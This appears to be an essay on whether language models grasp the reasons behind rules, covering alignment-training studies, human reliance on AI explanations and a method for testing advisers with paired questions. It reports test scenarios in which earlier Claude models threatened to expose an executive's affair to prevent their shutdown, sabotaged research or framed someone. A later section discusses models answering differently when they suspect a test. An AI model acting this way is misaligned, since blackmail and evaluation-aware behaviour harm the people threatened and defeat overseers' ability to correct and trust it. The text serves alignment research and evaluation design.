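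The objection works against the claim that a model's failures prove it lacks something all people have. It is less useful for deciding when to follow a model's advice, because the tests can locate a model's blind spots whether or not people share them. A model's blind spots also affect more people, since it gives the same bad advice to everyone who asks, while a friend's thoughtless advice about a family matter misleads one family.

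### Training on refusals and training on reasons

If a model can learn right answers without the reasons, a developer might try teaching it the reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried training with and without the reasons. They started with fictional scenarios in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Other scenarios tempted the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

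Claude Sonnet 4 showed the bad behavior that the three scenarios were designed to elicit in an average of 22% of runs. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of text and tested them again.

| Training text | Tokens | Took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI refuses similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI refuses similar temptations and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
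| The same, but more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. In both sets the AI always did the right thing, in situations much like the test. To produce the third set, the researchers told a model to think carefully about ethics and honesty, then deleted that instruction before training. The resulting answers discussed the AI's obligations, while many of the plain refusals didn't mention the temptation. Cutting all the sets to 8,000 conversations gave similar results, so the amount of text didn't cause the difference in outcome.

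The advice in the last row was about situations where a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the test. The researchers also had a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the trained model still gave in to the test's temptations 19% of the time.

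That last result is hard to attribute to the reasons alone, because rewriting an answer can improve the advice as well as the explanation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The comparison between plain and explained refusals is cleaner because the action was the same, though the explained refusals may also have been better written. Kutasov and colleagues present it only as an overall impression that teaching principles can work better than teaching behaviour alone. They think doing both works best.

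### Why the advice result counts for more

A model trained on refusals in similar scenarios could pass the test by repeating a memorized answer, such as "don't blackmail the person who is shutting you down". The moral advice contained no answer that close to the test, because the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI, and the AI had no email account or other tools to misuse. The model must have learned something more general from the advice, so this is a test of transfer, like the one on planetary orbits.

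Separate audits support this. On Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, models trained on scenarios like the test did not improve, even though they misbehaved less often in the test itself. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on the test is risky because it hides the symptom that testers would have noticed and leaves most of the problem in place. They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

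Other results suggest that the original safety training was shallow. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name is a surface detail and sabotage is equally wrong under any name. Most of the older training also used plain conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those conversations made later training reduce misbehaviour somewhat faster, even though the AI never needed the tools. Part of the good behaviour evidently depended on the conversation looking like an ordinary chat.

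The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement persisted through further training by reinforcement learning.

A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered more of it also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. They infer that the models had absorbed some of the content. However, these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved memory and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think.

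### Limits of the evidence

In all three main scenarios, the right choice was to resist the temptation. A model that had merely become more timid, or had learned to play a kinder character, would pass without understanding what is wrong with blackmail. The success of the stories fits that explanation quite well. A stricter test would add cases where the facts make a similar-looking act right. For example, the emails might show that Kyle is in danger and that telling someone about his private life could save him.

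Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The experiments used small and mid-sized models, and the methods may work differently on larger ones or at other companies. The researchers don't fully understand why the training works. Their audits cover a finite set of failures, so a score of zero doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

The researchers also write that these methods can't replace good reinforcement learning. If later training rewards cheating, a model may still learn to cheat. The strongest results came from the best of many training sets and mostly concerned a few kinds of misbehaviour, so the advice experiment shows only that such results are possible.

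Lazar describes an experiment in which his group asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes while making one outcome steadily better or worse. The models' choices were more coherent on subjects close to their safety training than on others. He suspects that the trained character doesn't extend much beyond those subjects, but his group hasn't tested this yet.

### Pairs that differ in one condition

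Training on pairs of situations that need opposite answers avoids rewarding timidity, because a model that always refuses gets half of them wrong. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, did this with workplace rules. Their model, Certo, has about four billion parameters and picks an action from a list instead of writing text. ("Cacheable" in the title refers to storing calculations for reuse and has nothing to do with cached answers.)

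In one pair, the policy is to release a payment but deny any request past the deadline. The two cases differ only in whether the request meets the deadline, and the tempting wrong action is always on the list.

The original version of Certo read the rules and each possible action together and chose perfectly on tasks like this. A faster version, which processed them separately, got 24% right when there were 17 actions to choose from. The researchers then trained the faster version on pairs and tested it on 150 new pairs. It got both answers right in 98.7% of them, compared with 30% before training. The earlier score was about what it would have got if its two answers were unrelated, since it had been right on 55% of single questions and 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30. A copy given the same amount of training on other material got 29% of the pairs right.

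The trained model also handled some kinds of rules it had not been trained on. It was always right when an action depended on several conditions, and 73% of the time when one rule took precedence over another.

### Changing only the rule

Rajput and colleagues nevertheless decline to say that the model follows rules, because they haven't run the control that would show it. Their pairs keep the rule fixed and change the facts. A model could answer many of them with a learned pattern, such as "late requests are denied", without using the stated rule at all. The missing test keeps the facts fixed and changes only the rule. These invented examples use the payment case:

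| Stated rule | Request | Correct action | Pattern "late means deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, but deny if late | On time | Release | Release |
| Release, but deny if late | Late | Deny | Deny |
| Deny, but release if late | Late | Release | Deny |
| No rule given | Late | Cannot be determined | Deny |

The first two rows are the kind of pair the researchers used, and the pattern gives the right answer for both, but it fails on the third. The fourth row checks whether the model uses the rule at all, because a model that answers just as confidently with the rule deleted can't have been relying on it. Rajput and colleagues also propose shuffling the rules among the questions. Because the model handled new kinds of rule, a pattern this crude is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a subtler one could still be influencing its answers.

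Another reason for caution is that nothing in these results suggests that skill with the invented rules carried over to real ones, though the samples are small. On 36 short questions about insurance, policies and contracts, the faster version scored 50% both before and after training on pairs, while the version that reads everything together scored 86%. When questions about real privacy policies replaced some of the artificial examples, accuracy on contracts fell from 87.0% to 77.7%, perhaps because the model then saw fewer of the artificial examples.

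A similar control could show whether the reasons given in training produced the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same refusals to use private emails, but with a different reason for each copy. The first copy's reason would be that using the emails hurts the person who wrote them, and the second's would be that company policy forbids it. The developer would then test both copies on a case where the policy allows using the emails but doing so would still hurt the person. If the copies had learned the reasons, the first should still refuse and the second should be more likely to use the emails. If they behaved alike, the reasons would have made no difference to that choice.

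## When a repeated rule is good enough to trust

Someone who wants good advice may not care whether the adviser understands the reasons for it. A tide table has no understanding of tides, but sailors are right to trust it because its predictions have been accurate. By the same argument, a language model that only repeats a rule is trustworthy if the rule nearly always holds.

But a tide table has advantages that a model's advice may lack. The Moon and Sun will move next year much as they did last year, so the table's past accuracy is a good guide to its future accuracy. The main exception is a storm, which can push the sea well above the predicted height, but sailors can easily check the weather forecast for one.

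People with a legal or medical question often can't tell whether their case is an exception. Someone who knows that the date on a guarantee can decide which law applies already knows most of what they need to ask. A good record is also weak evidence that an adviser will be right under new conditions. An adviser that had memorized China's old guarantee law could have been right for years and then wrong about new guarantees once the Civil Code replaced that law.

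### What a mistake costs

Suppose that 3% of the cases people bring to an adviser are exceptions to a rule. Adviser A always repeats the rule, so it is right 97% of the time and wrong about every exception. Adviser B reasons about each case and is right about 95% of ordinary cases and 85% of exceptions. Its overall accuracy is

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.85 ≈ 94.7%

Anyone who compared the two on a large random sample of cases would choose A.

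Now suppose that a mistake costs 1 in an ordinary case and 100 in an exception. A child's fever usually passes with rest and fluids, for example, but a baby under three months old with a fever needs a doctor urgently. The expected costs per case are

A: 0.03 × 100 = 3.0

B: 0.97 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.15 × 100 ≈ 0.5

B makes more mistakes than A, but they cost about a sixth as much in total. Other assumptions give different results:

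| Share of exceptions | Cost of a mistake in an exception | A's expected cost | B's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3% | 100 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 100 | 20.0 | 3.0 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, A is better as long as exceptions make up less than about 5.6% of cases. If exceptions make up 3% of cases, B becomes better once a mistake on an exception is about twice as bad as a mistake on an ordinary case.

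With the burning-oil rule, by contrast, a mistake does more harm in an ordinary case than in an exception. Someone who wrongly avoids using water on a little burning ethanol can still smother it with a lid, but pouring water on burning oil may injure them badly. If the harm from a mistake is scored as 100 in an ordinary case and 1 in an exception, A's expected harm is 0.03 and B's is about 4.9. For a household, an adviser that just repeats this rule is better than one that reasons and is wrong about one oil fire in twenty.

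A repeated rule can be good enough even when its exceptions are dangerous, provided that users can recognize most of them. In the fever example, if A's users recognized five out of six exceptions and got good advice elsewhere, A's expected loss would fall from 3.0 to 0.5, the same as B's.

### Whether explanations expose mistakes

An explanation might help users recognize exceptions, because they could notice when its reasons don't fit their case. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations help people notice wrong answers. They gave 308 people a model's answers to hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as the model.

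| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

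Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, but a consistent explanation can still be wrong.

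Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right for three cars in four. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time when it came with an explanation and 69.9% of the time when it didn't. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be chance.

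Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photos and one on its specifications. They followed the advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate in those cases.

All the groups would have done better by always following the advice, which was right 75% of the time. Their own accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%. People overrode some wrong advice, but they overrode right advice more than twice as often. When all mistakes are equally serious, these results favour trusting a reliable adviser.

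Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, and half of the model's answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. An explanation supporting the answer raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 67.7% of the right answers and only 46.9% of the wrong ones.

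The paper describes this as the only format that helped with both kinds of answer, but by its own figures, a summary of the model's reasoning also helped with both (66.0% and 51.0%). Each group had about 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could be due to chance. Still, asking a model for the case against its own answer takes little effort and may help.

### When people can check the reasoning

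The best evidence for explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each, taken from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, and showed them ChatGPT-5's answers. The model was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw its explanations corrected 47.5%. The explanations also raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's 60%.

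The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing part of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left it almost unchanged at 48.8% but made people more confident.

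The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation, whereas the value of a used car depends on facts about the market that aren't in the advert. But only 20 people saw each version of the LSAT test, so more studies would be needed to confirm this.

Noticing a mistake is also a different task from predicting what a model will answer, because an observer can correctly predict a wrong answer without noticing that it is wrong. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15.

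### Doctors and persuasive explanations

Experts should be better at checking explanations in their own field. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical terms may convince a layperson when a doctor would see the flawed reasoning.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

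Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time with the diagnosis alone. With the list, they followed a wrong top diagnosis at least 63.3% of the time. Radiologists seem to have done better with the reasoning than with the diagnosis alone because they followed correct advice more often. GPT-4 also gave more correct diagnoses when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%).

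Better explanations can make readers more likely to accept wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest scans. When the model's suggestion was wrong, a higher-quality rationale raised the odds that readers would accept it by 71%, while greater expertise lowered them by 46%. In one case, the model wrongly suggested a rare cancer but gave a strong rationale, and four of five readers accepted it.

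*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that citations can have a similar effect. Physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted the model's right answer 77% of the time when they judged that a cited source supported it, and 34% otherwise. But physicians who were right when the model was wrong kept their answer only 35% of the time if they thought a source supported the model, compared with 92% otherwise.

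This seems to conflict with the result for links in the general-knowledge experiment, but that experiment controlled who saw links, while the physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive. Some may have judged a source supportive because they already believed the answer.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped.

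The adviser could warn users about exceptions itself, but Guo and colleagues found that adding "I don't know" to the options on medical questions could make models choose wrong answers more often. So it is safer to find out how an adviser handles exceptions before people rely on it.

### Testing an adviser from the outside

An evaluator who has no access to a model's weights can still run a useful test:

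1. Choose a rule that the adviser's users rely on.
2. Write down its cause, as a list of the facts that decide the outcome, and have an expert check the list.
3. Write pairs of questions, each with one surface variant and one cause-changing variant.
4. Ask each question several times, always in a new conversation. Count a pair as right only if both answers are right.
5. In another conversation, ask the adviser for its account of the rule. Have someone who hasn't seen its answers write down what the account implies for each variant, then compare.

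An adviser that guesses yes or no at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. Adviser A would score zero despite being right 97% of the time in use. Adviser B would score about 81% (0.95 × 0.85) if its mistakes on the two halves of a pair are independent.

Asking a model to explain itself can lower its accuracy, according to work that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, so it is better to ask for the explanation in a separate conversation. They also warn that artificial questions may contain hidden patterns that a model can exploit, so people should write the question variants, or at least check them.

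For the burning-oil rule, the main question is whether water will sink into a liquid hot enough to boil it. These pairs change the answer in different ways:

| What changes | Surface variant (correct answer: no) | Cause-changing variant (correct answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| The fuel | A cupful of peanut oil is burning in a deep steel tub. Will ten litres of water, poured gently, put it out safely? | The same question about a cupful of ethanol |
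| The type of alcohol | The same question about a cupful of octanol | The same question about a cupful of methanol |
| The temperature | The oil in my wok is on fire. Is it safe to run water into it? | The oil in my wok caught fire this morning. The fire is out and the wok is cold. Is it safe to run water into it? |
| Whether there is any hot oil | A tea towel is burning in a pan of hot oil. Will a jug of water put it out safely? | A tea towel is burning in an empty sink. Will a jug of water put it out safely? |

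If the adviser explains that water sinks into the hot oil, boils and throws the oil into the air, that explanation gives no reason to avoid water in any of the cause-changing variants. If the adviser still answers "no" about ethanol, it can state the cause but isn't applying it. If the adviser says only that water makes burning liquids explode, a "yes" about ethanol probably came from something else, such as the heuristic about alcohols that the octanol question is meant to detect.

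The pair score measures how well the adviser tracks the cause, but someone deciding whether to use the adviser should also look at its two error rates separately. They can then calculate the expected harm, as above, from those rates, an estimate of how common exceptions are, and the harm each kind of mistake does. For oil fires, a mistake on a surface variant matters far more than the other kind.

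### How many pairs to use

If an adviser gets a share p of n pairs right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is about 20 percentage points with 25 pairs, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. A handful of pairs is enough to tell A from B, but telling an adviser that scores 70% from one that scores 80% takes nearly 300 pairs for each if they answer different sets.

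The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but 100 pairs about oil fires would mostly depend on the same few facts. It is better to spread the pairs over many rules. With m pairs for each rule and a correlation of r between results on the same rule, the n pairs are worth only about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. If r is 0.3, ten pairs on each of ten rules are worth about 27, for a margin of 19 points. Two pairs on each of 50 rules are worth about 77, for a margin of 11. The result then describes how the adviser handles rules of that kind in general, not whether it understands oil fires.

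Asking the same question repeatedly shows how much the adviser's answers vary, but it doesn't add pairs. An adviser that gets 30 out of 30 independent pairs right could still fail up to about 10% of such pairs. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 pairs without a failure. The difference between those limits matters when a mistake would be very serious.

### If the model suspects a test

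A model may answer differently when a question looks like part of a test. A neat question about ten litres of water and a steel tub resembles a puzzle, so the model may check for an exception that it would miss in a hurried message from someone's kitchen. The test would then overstate how well the model handles exceptions. Or the model may treat the question as a check on its safety and advise against water in every case, which would make it look worse than it is.

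Paired scoring gives some protection, because a model that becomes more cautious, or more eager to find exceptions, will tend to get one half of the pair wrong. It gives no protection against a model that reasons more carefully during tests. Suppose B is right about 85% of exceptions in the test but only 60% in ordinary use. With the losses from the fever example, its expected loss in use would be about 1.2 instead of 0.5, and the test result would not show the difference.

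An evaluator can ask each question in two styles, once as an exam question and once as a message a worried person might type, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. A large gap between the scores would suggest the exam results are a poor guide to ordinary use, although the irrelevant details might also make the question harder. A small gap is only mildly reassuring, because the model might recognize both styles as tests.

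Grading the adviser's past answers to real users avoids the problem, since nobody wrote those questions as a test. But it requires access to the conversations and an expert who can tell which cases were exceptions. If exceptions make up 3% of cases, finding 100 of them would mean reading more than 3,000 conversations.
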